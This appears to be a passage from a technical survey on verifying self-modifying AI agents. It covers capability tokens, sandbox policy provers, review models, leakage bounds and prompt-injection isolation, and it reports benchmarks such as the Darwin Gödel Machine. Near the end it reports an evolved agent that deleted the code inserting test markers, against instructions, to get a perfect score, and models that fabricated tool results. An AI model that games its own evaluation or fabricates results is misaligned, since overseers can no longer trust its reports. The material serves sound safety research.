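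SafeJIT also avoids rewriting code in place. It writes new machine code into fresh memory, makes that memory executable and read-only, and never changes it again. Values that change, such as cached property lookups, go into data cells that the code reads. When a function needs new machine code, the old code stays in memory because an unfinished call may still be running it. Once instructions are at an address, the proof can therefore treat their presence there as a permanent fact, so Ebner needs no special reasoning about self-modifying code.

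The example agent's loader could use the same arrangement, putting each new tool in unused memory and leaving the existing code alone. By the frame rule, all the earlier proofs would still hold, provided the new tool can write only to its own memory. But the loader can't rely on a single proof about the generator, because the generator is a language model and nobody has a proof about everything it might write. The agent could have the model write its tools in a restricted language, as Garby and colleagues do, and use a verified compiler to translate them. Otherwise each tool needs its own proof.

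### When both versions are right and the switch is wrong

A live update replaces the code of a running program while keeping its memory and open connections. The Linux tool Ksplice installs security fixes in the kernel this way. The new code usually needs its data in a different form, so an update includes a converter, a function that turns the old state into the new form. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) presents a way to check the old code, the new code and the converter together.

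Suppose the old version has the invariant I and the new version has the invariant J. A proof that the new code preserves J is not enough, because J has to be true when the new code takes over. One also has to show that

I(s) implies J(convert(s))

for every state s in which the update can happen.

One of Hayden and colleagues' examples is a server that stores a collection of numbers. The old version allows duplicates and the new one doesn't. Suppose deleting a number removes only the first copy found. This is correct in the new version because the server checks for duplicates whenever it adds a number. Now a user of the old version adds 3 twice, and the server switches to the new version with a converter that leaves the list unchanged. If the user then deletes 3, the server still reports that 3 is in the collection. Each version is correct when it starts from an empty list, but the converter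 gives the new version a list that it could never have produced itself.

An update at the wrong moment can cause an error even if the converter is correct. Suppose an update changes the example agent's counter from euros to cents. The limit is 10 euros, the agent has spent 8, and a request for 2 euros arrives. The old code confirms that 8 + 2 ≤ 10. The update then runs, and the converter correctly changes `spent` to 800 and `limit` to 1000. In most systems, a function that has already started continues with its old code, so the next step adds 2 to `spent`. The counter now shows 802 cents, but the agent has committed 1,000. Allowing updates only between requests prevents this and leaves fewer states to check.

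To verify an update, Hayden and colleagues merge both versions and the converter into one ordinary program. A flag records whether the update has happened. At each point where an update is allowed, the merged program arbitrarily chooses to update or continue. When old code calls a function, the flag determines whether the old or new version runs. They proved that the merged program violates a specification exactly when the updated program could. Existing tools can therefore do the checking, even though they don't support updates.

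Hayden and colleagues tried two such tools, Thor and Otter. Thor can give a full proof, but it could handle only their small examples. It found a bug they had accidentally introduced in the version of the duplicate-removing converter that was meant to be correct. It proved that this converter keeps every number, but could not prove that only one copy of each remains, which is the property the new version depends on. Otter explores paths through a program but does not guarantee that it covers them all. It handled six successive updates to Redis, a widely used database with about 12,000 lines of code at the time, after they restricted what a client could do between the operations being checked. On average, checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version, because the tools had to consider a switch at each possible point.

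Defining a correct update in general is also hard. Requiring the new version to behave just like the old one would forbid bug fixes. Another proposal requires the updated program to eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached by itself. Hayden and colleagues illustrate the problem with this definition using a file server whose new version limits the number of connections from one computer. If a computer already has too many connections open and keeps them open, the server never reaches such a state. Disconnecting every user would satisfy the definition, but users would not consider that a successful update. Hayden and colleagues conclude that programmers should state the specific properties an update must preserve, for example that a stored value is still there afterward.

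### Stopping, checking and restarting

Most self-modifying agents are easier to verify because they edit source files that take effect at the next start. Xu's agent rewrote the harness it was running on, but an outer program checked the new file before any tasks ran on it. L3M, the agent runtime by Eisenach and colleagues, also loads new tools at start-up. The code in memory stays fixed during each run, so ordinary proof rules apply. No function continues running old code after an update, and the operating system's usual handling of the instruction cache when it starts a program is enough.

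The files the agent leaves on disk still connect one run to the next. Let D be a statement about these files, such as "the saved total is at least what the agent has spent". If D is true before the first run and every version preserves it, then D is true at the start of every run, however many times the agent rewrites itself. Since someone may stop the agent at any moment, each version has to keep D true throughout its run, not just restore it at the end.

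Restarting therefore doesn't remove the need for a correct converter. If the old counter saved its total in euros and the new one reads it as cents, a restart produces the same kind of error as a live update. But with a restart, the conversion happens at one known point with nothing else running, so it is an ordinary program with a precondition and postcondition.

This reasoning depends on the loader running the same code that it checked. If the agent can still edit a file after the check, the check guarantees nothing about the code that runs. The loader can prevent this by copying the files to a place where the agent can't write, then checking and loading the copy. It must use the copy for the whole run, because an edit to the original files could otherwise take effect partway through. Python, for instance, reads a module's file when the program first imports it, which may be hours after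 the start. Checking files at start-up also doesn't cover code that the agent adds during the run, if it can execute text that the model has just written.

A restart loses whatever existed only in memory or in an open connection. Live updating exists because many web services can't accept that interruption. An agent often loses less, since its harness can save the conversation with the model as text and reload it, but it may still lose a login session or the output of a program it had started. If the agent stops after sending a paid request and before the answer arrives, the new version has no record of whether the seller charged for it. A counter that saves the price to disk before the request is sent keeps total spending within the limit, but the agent may still buy the same thing twice.

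## Limiting what changing code is allowed to do

A proof about what a tool does has to be redone whenever the agent rewrites the tool. One way to avoid this is to focus the proofs on a harness that stays fixed, and to prove little about new code except that it can do only what its author could already do. In the example agent, the model can already change files in one folder through requests to the file tool, and spend money through requests to the counter. If a tool the model writes can only make those same requests, the proofs about the harness cover it too, because they already assume the model might send any requests.

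L3M, an agent runtime that Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon released in the autumn of 2026, is written in Lean. Its agents also write their tools in Lean, so Lean's type checker can enforce limits on a new tool before it runs.

### Tokens and effect types

A capability token is an unforgeable value that code must hold to perform a given kind of action. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. On an ordinary computer, a program that opens a file supplies only the file's name, and the operating system checks whether the user may open it. Every program therefore has all the permissions of the user who runs it. With tokens, a program has only the permissions that its caller passes to it.

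Each L3M agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. When the agent starts, the harness creates one token for each kind of authority in the grant. The file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the network token lists the computers it may contact. Only the module that defines a kind of token can construct one, and a check in every build rejects code that constructs one elsewhere.

Tokens are useless if a tool can bypass them and call the operating system directly. A Lean function that does so normally has `IO` in its type, and a function of that type can do anything the operating system permits. L3M's tools don't get `IO`. Their code produces actions of an unknown kind m, using only the operations that the harness supplies for m. L3M groups these operations into effect classes. Slightly simplified, the one for the network is:

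```
class NetEffects (m) where
    fetch : NetToken → Request → m Response
```

Since nothing in the tool's code reveals what m is, the tool can build actions only from the operations it receives. A tool that receives only `NetEffects` can fetch web pages, but its author cannot make it delete a file. Calling `fetch` also requires a token. The tool's type therefore shows which permissions it requests, and the owner can read the type without reading the rest of the code.

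The type limits the kinds of action a tool can take but usually not the targets of those actions, because the tool may not work out a web address until it runs. L3M leaves checking targets to the providers, the small pieces of harness code that carry out the operations. The network provider compares each address with the hosts listed in the token before it sends anything.

### One tool, from file to execution

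Suppose an agent repeatedly needs a count of the comments marked "TODO" in a project. The model could read every file itself, which costs many model calls. In an example from Eisenach and colleagues, it writes a tool to do the reading instead:

1. The agent saves the tool as `todos.lean` in its folder of programs. This is an ordinary file edit, and nothing runs the new code yet.
2. At the agent's next start, the harness checks the tool's form, a step called the seal. The file must contain a single expression, with no instructions to Lean itself. The harness checks this before Lean fully processes the expression, because processing Lean source can already run code. It then checks the names that the expression uses. They may not include unsafe code, a way of constructing a token, or any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.
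3. Lean checks the type. The tool must declare the effect classes it uses, and this one declares only `FsReadEffects`, for reading files. If its code also tried to fetch a web page, it would fail here, because the type makes an operation available only if the tool has declared its class.
4. The harness checks that self-written tools may use the declared classes at all. There are eleven such classes, and running shell commands is not among them. It also checks that the agent holds the necessary tokens. If the agent has no network token, the model is never offered a tool that needs one.
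5. The model calls the tool, now named `Program_todos`, and the harness passes it the agent's tokens.
6. The tool asks to read a file and supplies the file token. The provider confirms that the path stays inside the agent's folders, refuses to follow symbolic links, and returns the text.
7. The tool counts the comments in all the files and gives the model a summary.

Nobody has proved that the tool counts correctly, and it may miss half the comments. But it can't change a file or contact another computer. A date converter that tried to reset the agent's budget would fail too, because L3M keeps the budget on a Git branch that the agent cannot write to. (Git is a system that stores the history of a set of files, and a branch is one line of that history.)

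### What the theorems cover

L3M's theorems are about individual checks, and each leaves something to argument, assumption or testing:

| Guarantee | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens match the grant | At start-up, the harness creates tokens only for authority in the grant | That other code can't forge a token, which the build check enforces |
| A self-written tool adds no authority | An accepted tool contains no forbidden syntax, and every constant it names directly is on the permitted list | That Lean processes the source safely, and that the providers behave as described |
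| Risky calls go to review | With the default settings, this holds for every call that the harness can't undo and no token limits | That the reviewer judges well |
| File edits can be undone | Restoring a saved file gives back the old bytes | That Git returns the bytes it stored |

No theorem covers the whole path from the source file to the running tool. Eisenach and colleagues argue from the design that the three checks together confine a malicious tool, and support this with tests. They state that there is no proof that a malicious source file can't affect the machine while Lean is loading it. This gap is important because the model chooses that file.

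There is also no safety theorem for a whole session. As the saved total in `total.txt` showed, two modules can each keep their own guarantees and still fail together, and theorems about separate checks don't rule that out. The trusted base is also large, and includes Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel, Git, and six small C files that make the system calls. Necula and Lee's host had a far smaller trusted base but required a proof with every program, while L3M's agents only need to write code that passes the checks.

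Writing the harness in Lean means the theorems are about the code that runs, so there is no separate model to keep up to date. A rewrite of L3M that breaks a theorem doesn't build, unless the agent also edits the theorem.

### Passing authority and budget to a child

An agent that can start other agents could escape its limits by giving a child more authority than it has itself. To prevent this, L3M compares grants. A grant has one entry for each kind of authority, such as the network, the shell or Git, and g ≤ h means that no entry in g permits more than the matching entry in h. The harness looks up the parent's grant in its own records and starts the child only if

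requested grant ≤ parent's grant.

It refuses a request that is too wide instead of trimming it. No agent can issue a grant to itself.

Even a direct child of the root, the agent at the top of the tree, can have a grant that includes permissions the root's grant lacks, and L3M includes a formal example. This is possible because a parent can let its child use the parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. The theorem therefore limits each agent's grant to the root's grant plus the branches and mailboxes of every agent above that agent, including the root. It covers every sequence of grants that the agents can make, but not a later grant from a human.

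The theorem also doesn't limit an agent to what its immediate parent may do. Suppose A may use the network, its child B may not, and B has a child C. A can later give C network access, even though B has none, because the harness compares the new grant with A's permissions, not B's. If the owner kept B off the network because B handles private files, B must not be able to pass those files to C.

L3M handles budgets as loans. An agent with 100 model calls left might lend 30 to one child and 50 to another, which leaves 20 for itself. If a parent with limit L lends c₁, …, cₙ in one batch and has r left, the theorem is:

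c₁ + … + cₙ + r ≤ L

When a child is retired, its loan returns to its parent, which can lend again. The theorem covers only a single batch. Extending it to a whole run would need an invariant that also accounts for later loans and returns.

### Undo and review

Some harm matters less if the harness can reverse it. L3M saves a file's old contents in Git before a file tool changes it, and can later rewind the agent and its files to an earlier point. The formal model represents a file edit as a pair (`old`, `new`), which applies only if the file contains `old` and replaces it with `new`. The reverse edit is (`new`, `old`), so applying an edit and then its reverse restores the original contents. If someone else has changed the file in the meantime, the reverse edit in this model fails and leaves their changes in place.

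L3M can't take back a web request or a commit it has sent to another computer, so it classes a tool as tame if the harness can undo its effects or if a token limited its reach in advance. Editing a file is tame because the harness can undo the edit, and sending commits to a particular server is tame because the owner approved that server when writing the grant. Tame tools run without review, but they can still do harm. For example, an agent could send a password to an approved server. Shell commands are neither reversible nor limited in advance, so every shell call goes to review by default.

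In a review, a second model reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether the call is safe. If it is judged safe, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the agent can switch to a safer alternative, withdraw the call, or defend it. A human decides only if the two models still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues point out that users approve about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, so asking about every action provides little oversight. They treat the tokens as the security boundary and review as an additional defence that can fail.

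### The cost in finished work

Eisenach and colleagues measured how these limits affect performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a task on a computer and tests the result. Every setup used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
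| Claude Code without permission checks | 59.5% | 4.43 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 million |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 7.74 million |
| L3M with tame tools, none self-written | 24.3% | 6.17 million |

The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is the best measure of how much the limits reduce performance, since only the available tools differ. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. Measured by successful attempts instead of tasks, the share is just over half (18 with tame tools, 34 with the shell). Self-written tools appear to add little, since the difference between 24.3% (nine of 37 tasks) and 27.0% (ten) is one task. However, five of the 18 successful attempts used such tools, and nobody had tuned the instructions to encourage their use.

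The gap between L3M and Claude Code is weaker evidence about the limits. Eisenach and colleagues warn that they had not tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or handling of long histories, and they expect its results to improve. Claude Code's shell also had network access, which L3M's ordinary shell tool lacks.

Review barely affected the success rate. L3M solved 40.5% of the tasks when the harness automatically approved unresolved disagreements and 43.2% when it rejected them, and neither result differs significantly from the 41.7% without review. Review required about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens per attempt, although many of the extra tokens came from a cheaper model. The agent switched to a tame alternative in about 6% of reviewed calls, and 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a human would have had to settle. These figures do not measure how often review would stop an attack.

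### Checking each request as it arrives

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, enforces a similar rule without a special type system. Agents write tools in TypeScript, a common programming language, and the tools run in a separate process whose only way to reach the runtime is a single function. Every request through that function has to meet all of these conditions:

- the agent is still active;
- it holds a capability for the resource;
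- the request is within the limits set for the current task;
- a fixed policy or a human approves it;
- enough budget remains;
- the request uses one of the runtime's own operations.

Human approval can't make up for a missing capability. If an agent writes itself a tool for deleting files, the tool runs, but its requests fail unless the agent was already allowed to delete those files.

An L3M tool that needs the network without declaring it fails before it runs, while in Agent libOS the problem appears only when the tool makes the request. Agent libOS does let the model write in TypeScript, a language it is likely to handle well. Agent libOS's limits also depend on the separate process having no other way to reach anything outside itself, which Zhang does not claim to have proved for arbitrary TypeScript.

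Zhang tested the runtime with 33 scripted tasks, some of which attempted forbidden actions. It allowed no unauthorised actions and blocked no permitted ones, with 119 recorded actions in each count. Of the 29 actions performed by a simple wrapper that just ran the requested tools, 20 were unauthorised. Zhang made the wrapper deliberately basic, so the comparison doesn't show how existing products would perform. The full runtime still allowed no unauthorised actions when Zhang removed its approval step, so these tasks provide no evidence that the step improves safety. In twelve further runs, covering four kinds of work with a single configuration of a real model, the agent stayed within its limits and completed its task every time.

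Agent libOS also handles the case where a restart loses the answer to a paid request. It records the request on disk before sending it. If the runtime stops before the answer arrives, Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown when it starts again and doesn't automatically repeat the request. This prevents the restart from causing a second purchase, though someone may have to check whether the first one went through.

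### Proving what a new permission adds

An agent that works for days may need a permission that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains that when OpenShell, the company's runtime for agents, blocks a network request, the agent can propose a new rule for its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. For example, the rule might let one program change files in a single folder of a GitHub repository. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal.

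The agent also explains why it wants the change, but a confused or compromised agent might understate what the rule allows. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* therefore calls for a separate program, the policy prover, to work out what authority the proposal adds. The prover can either establish that the permissions it models stay within a boundary or find a specific action outside that boundary.

A prototype described by zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, shows how this works. An action a consists of a program, a host, a port, a protocol layer, a method such as GET or PUT, and a path. Let N(a) mean that the new policy allows a, and let M(a) mean that the owner's maximum policy allows it. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for an action that satisfies

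N(a) ∧ ¬M(a).

If there is no such action, the new policy stays within the maximum. Suppose the maximum allows only GET requests to a repository, which read data, and the proposal adds PUT requests, which can change files, under `/docs/`. The solver would return something like "PUT `/docs/a.txt`", which a reviewer can understand without reading either policy. The prototype doesn't yet handle some rules, such as those that forbid an action or those that set conditions on the parameters in a web address. It reports these as unsupported instead of treating them as safe.

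The same method can decide which proposals need a human. In a draft change to OpenShell, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, has the prover ask four questions about each proposal:

- Does it open network addresses where cloud machines often hand out credentials?
- Does it let a program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect reach a host for which the agent has a credential?
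- Does it let a program use a credential on a host it couldn't reach before?
- Does it add a new method, such as PUT, on a host that the program already reaches with a credential?

If every answer is no and the owner has switched on automatic approval, the rule takes effect in about a second. Otherwise it waits for a reviewer. In a demonstration, the agent automatically got permission to read a public file. Its request to write a file with a GitHub credential went to review, where the demonstration script approved it in place of a person. The draft reports this demonstration and software tests, but no benchmark of how often the prover would stop a harmful change.

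The second question guards against a mistake that OpenShell's developers describe. In their example, a policy meant to be read-only allows only reading through GitHub's web interface, but it also lets `git` connect to GitHub. Git uses its own protocol, which the rules about GET and PUT don't cover, so an agent with a suitable credential can still upload changes even though each layer of the sandbox works as designed.

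None of the four questions concerns private data. Under the draft's criteria, a rule that lets the agent send data to an unknown server without using a credential passes automatically, so the agent could send out the contents of the project's files. Also checking the rule against a maximum policy that lists the permitted hosts would catch this.

*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the comparison of policies as a containment query, which checks whether one policy allows more than another. In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced a move to Cedar, a policy language, partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always give an answer. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for programs in general, but a policy language can be restricted enough to make one possible.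 The answer concerns only the policy, so the owner still has to trust the sandbox to enforce it.

### Harm within the permissions

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent can do a great deal of harm without exceeding its permissions. The example agent can spend its whole budget on worthless data and fill its folder with wrong results. L3M's threat model assumes that an attacker has taken over the model completely and can do everything the model's grant allows. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can read a key and send files to a server can publish the key. The model might also persuade its owner to do something harmful, and no token limits what it writes in its replies.

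Limiting what the code is allowed to do lets its owner know the worst case in advance, and new code doesn't make that case worse. This works well for money, since the owner can set the limit at an amount they can afford to lose. It works less well for secrets, because a single permitted message may be enough to leak a password.

A better answer for secrets is to divide the permissions between agents. In one arrangement that Eisenach and colleagues describe, a private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent can search the web but can't see the project. The private agent sends the researcher a question of exactly k bytes. Let S be the source code, M the question, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the information that is already public. I(S; E | Z) is the number of bits that E reveals about S to someone who knows Z, and H(M | Z) is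 the amount of information in the question. If S can affect E only through M, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k.

The researcher can't reveal more about the source code than it received, however many requests it sends. A 100-byte question can therefore leak at most 800 bits, which is far too little for a large program but enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. Repeated questions can leak more, and the limit fails if the private agent can signal in other ways, such as by varying when it sends questions. L3M can give the two agents separate permissions, but it doesn't limit the total leaked or prove that the private agent has no other way to signal.

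The same arrangement can restrict what information reaches the agent. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, and some contain hidden instructions. The agent writes a tool that gives each report to a temporary agent with no access to the project or the network, and asks it whether the report describes a certain kind of fault. The tool turns the reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the main agent. An attacker who takes over the temporary agent can make the answer wrong but can't send instructions to the main agent.

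Agent libOS instead labels sensitive data and checks whether each recipient may receive it. If an agent combines a private file with a public one, the result counts as private, even if the model seems to have ignored the private part. This catches some leaks that ordinary permissions allow, but it also blocks harmless messages unless a human releases them one at a time. Zhang doesn't claim to prove noninterference.

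A stricter approach is to compare each action with the request that led to it. Hu and colleagues propose this for device drivers that a model rewrites for each machine. The driver plans commands for a disk but can't send them. A fixed program, the mediator, holds the operating system's original request and sends a command only if it matches that request.

Suppose the operating system requests a write from a buffer to disk blocks 100 to 107, but the driver tries to write to blocks 200 to 207. Permission checks would allow this, because the driver is allowed to read the buffer and block 200 is a valid address. The mediator compares 200 with the requested 100 and rejects the write before the disk overwrites anything. A new version of the driver needs no new proof, because the mediator and its specification stay the same.

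Hu and colleagues list six conditions for this to work. Three depend on the kind of action:

- The mediator must be able to tell from a single action which operation it belongs to.
- It must have access to everything that the specification depends on.
- It must be able to group the actions of each operation and put them in order.

The other three depend on how engineers build the system:

- Every outside effect must go through the mediator.
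- The possible results of an action must form a fixed list.
- The code must explicitly ask for data to survive a crash, so that the mediator can check this too.

Disk commands can meet these conditions, but a file system's individual block writes do not, because the same write could be part of creating, renaming or damaging a folder. The mediator would have to reconstruct most of the file system to tell which. The proposal is a position paper with no implementation, formal proof or measurements, so the overhead of the checks is unknown.

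An agent's owner could use the same method for some requests. If the request is to buy two tickets for a particular train, a mediator can compare the train, the date and the number of tickets with the request before it pays. If the request is to find a good laptop for under 1,000 euros, the mediator can check the price, but not whether the laptop is good, because it has no specification for that.

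## What must be shown before a rewrite is accepted

Tokens and mediators limit what new tools can do without requiring any proof about the tools, as long as the harness that enforces the limits stays the same. An agent that may also rewrite its harness needs a stronger acceptance check. This check examines one rewrite at a time, but the owner wants a guarantee that covers all of them.

### An argument that covers every later version

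An induction over versions gives such a guarantee. It has five premises:

- The invariant is true when the first version starts, and the first version keeps it true.
- A rewrite takes effect only after a checker has accepted a proof that it preserves the invariant. If the invariant is true before the switch, it must be true just after the switch and stay true while the new version runs.
- The checker is sound, so it accepts only proofs of true statements.
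- The invariant is the same statement every time.
- The parts of the agent that have no proof, such as the model, cannot make the invariant false.

The invariant therefore holds throughout the life of every version. This is Hoare's argument about loops, with rewrites in place of iterations.

Suppose the example agent has 10 euros and keeps a running total on disk. The invariant is:

money spent ≤ saved total ≤ 10 euros

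Version 0 adds each price to the saved total before it sends the request, and refuses any purchase that would take the total above 10 euros. It buys something for 4 euros, so the money spent and the saved total are both 4 euros.

Version 1 sends a request again if no answer arrives. In the agent's first draft, the saved total goes up only once per purchase. The checker rejects this draft because a seller might charge for both attempts. If the agent had already spent 4 euros, a 3-euro purchase could bring the money spent to 10 euros but the saved total to only 7. In the corrected draft, each attempt raises the saved total, and the checker accepts the proof. The agent then makes the purchase in two attempts, which brings the saved total to 10 euros and the money spent to 7 or 10, depending on whether the seller charges once or twice.

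Version 2 counts in cents. Its proof also covers the converter, which turns the saved total of 10 into 1,000. Since the limit is now 1,000 cents, version 2 refuses all further purchases. If the seller charged only once, the agent can't use its last 3 euros, but the invariant is still true.

The conclusion can fail if any one of the premises is false:

- *The invariant is false at the start.* The agent had already spent 6 euros when someone created the file with a total of 0. Every later proof is valid, and the agent can spend 16 euros.
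- *One rewrite skips the check.* The owner waives the check for small edits, and one of them resets the total to 0 whenever the file is missing. The proofs for all later versions assume a correct total at the switch, so they no longer guarantee anything about the money. If the acceptance check is part of the harness, an unchecked edit could also remove it.
- *The checker is unsound.* The 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepted for any formula would have let any rewrite through. If the agent may replace the checker as well, someone has to show that the new one is sound, and Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.
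- *The invariant changes.* The proof for version 2 limits the money spent since the last restart instead of the money spent in total. The checker accepts it, and the agent can spend another 10 euros after every restart.
- *An unproved part gets around the code.* The agent's folder contains a credit card number, and the model types it into a web form. Every proof about the saved total is still correct, but this payment never went through the counter.

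### The Gödel machine

An invariant says nothing about whether a rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It consists of:

- a problem solver, which acts in the world and need not be good at first;
- a utility function u, typically the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life;
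- axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial software, the costs of its actions, the utility function and whatever is known about its surroundings;
- a proof searcher, which runs many small proof-generating programs and gives more time to those it considers more probable;
- a candidate program called `switchprog`, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

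The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since a program can print its own code. The proof-generating programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule, so they cannot insert an invalid step.

The searcher looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(run `switchprog` at time t₁) > u(do not run it at time t₁)

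The time t₁ matters because the machine's state keeps changing during the search. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine confirms that t₁ has not passed, waits until then, and hands control to `switchprog`.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that such a rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The target theorem mentions only one candidate, but the utility of not switching to it includes the chance that the machine may find a better rewrite if it keeps searching. A proof that switching has higher utility is therefore also a proof that switching is better than waiting for any alternative.

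"Optimal" here is relative to the axioms and to what the current searcher would go on to find. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. Consistency is also a weak condition, because consistent axioms can be false. If they wrongly state that a seller never charges twice, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever earns a reward, but the machine starts with a very general method that needs a long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it should interrupt the set-up and press the lever. In another example, making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is clearly worth the moment it takes, so the machine needn't calculate the exact utility of making the change or of leaving the software as it is. For other problems, no target theorem can be proved, so the machine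 keeps its original software.

### Why benefit is harder to prove than an invariant

Suppose the example agent rewrites its date converter to recognise more formats. To preserve file confinement, the new converter must not write to the disk, and a proof of this can follow the code line by line. The proof doesn't depend on which dates people use or how the model responds.

A proof that the new converter is beneficial would have to establish how often the new formats occur, how much a correct conversion is worth, and whether the tool's longer description will cause the model to make mistakes. The last point requires a theory of how a change in the prompt affects a network with billions of parameters. The proof would then have to compare these effects with everything the agent might do if it kept the old converter, including adopting a better rewrite it might find later.

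Proving that a rewrite is beneficial requires knowing how likely the model is to produce each text, because the benefit is an expected value. The confinement proof can ignore how the model works because it covers every text the model could produce. Benefit also can't be proved one module at a time, because a slower file tool may be worth having if it makes the rest of the agent more reliable.

Schmidhuber also describes a weaker rule that allows the machine to switch if it can prove that the rewrite doesn't lower its utility. This resembles preserving an invariant, but the proof still has to compare expected utility with and without the rewrite.

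The acceptance check can therefore have two parts: a proof that the rewrite preserves the invariant, and a test of whether the rewrite improves the agent's work. If the test is misleading, the agent gets worse at it but still stays within its budget.

### Accepting rewrites on benchmark results

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program but replaced the proof with tests, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Their system starts with one coding agent, which has a language model with fixed weights, a tool for shell commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

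1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more, up to 200 for the best agents in one of the two experiments.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

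A child doesn't have to beat its parent to join the archive. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. This lets the system keep a version that performs badly but leads to something better, and the ancestry of the best agent included two such drops in performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants.

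After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The additions included more precise file editing and a step in which a model chooses the best of several attempts. They also helped a model that wasn't used in the search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one.

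In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people guides the choice of the next feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The main experiments still kept some parts fixed, including the language model, the range of tasks, the evaluation and the selection of parents.

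On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. On predicting whether a conference accepted a given paper, the median rose from zero to 71% (95% confidence interval 59–75%), compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewing agent. The first agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format.

The meta agents' improvements also carried over to a new subject. Given 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades mathematics solutions, the original meta agent made no progress in the median run, while meta agents from the earlier runs on other subjects reached 63%. In runs of 200 rounds that could also keep rewriting the meta agent, starting with the original led to 61% and starting with one from the earlier runs led to 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier runs may therefore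 have saved time without raising the final level. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that a rewrite helps on similar tasks, but they are noisy. A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well that version performs.

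Test results are weak evidence for a safety property. If an agent completes 200 tasks without writing outside its folder, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to tasks drawn in the same way, and an attacker who knows that the file tool mishandles `..` will use it every time. Both research teams ran their agents in sandboxes, so the sandbox, rather than the tests, limited the damage a bad rewrite could do.

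A rewrite can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tried to evolve an agent whose model would stop inventing tool results. The model sometimes wrote out a fictitious test run as plain text instead of calling the tool. The harness inserted markers at each real tool call, and a hidden function searched for them in the model's own text, where they could appear only if the model was imitating a call. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two rewrites by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the function found nothing. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the fabrication.

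The agent couldn't see or edit the scoring function, but the function relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit.

### A judge outside the part being rewritten

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites the way it searches for mathematical proofs. The agent can change the prompts, tools and procedure in its workspace. A fixed program outside the workspace, called the trusted runtime, runs Lean to check the proofs, records the scores and manages the benchmark.

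The runtime ignores the agent's own report of success. It combines the original theorem with the proof that the agent returned, and has Lean check the result. Several further rules close off ways of cheating:

- The returned proof may not contain top-level Lean commands, which could replace the theorem with an easier one.
- It may not contain `sorry` or `admit`, which tell Lean to accept a gap.
- The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the workspace.
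- The runtime watches its own files and the checker's settings, and reverts or rejects any change to them.

Deleting a marker wouldn't help this agent, because the runtime works out the result for itself.

The agent's first version tried each proof once and solved 12.7% of 244 test problems, mostly from school competitions. After 15 generations, the best version that Li and colleagues tested solved 45.1%. Most of the gain came from a simple loop in which the agent writes a whole proof, reads Lean's error messages and repairs the proof. The agent also learned to check whether lemmas exist before citing them. The best hand-designed system that Li and colleagues mention, which uses a different model, solves 99.2%.

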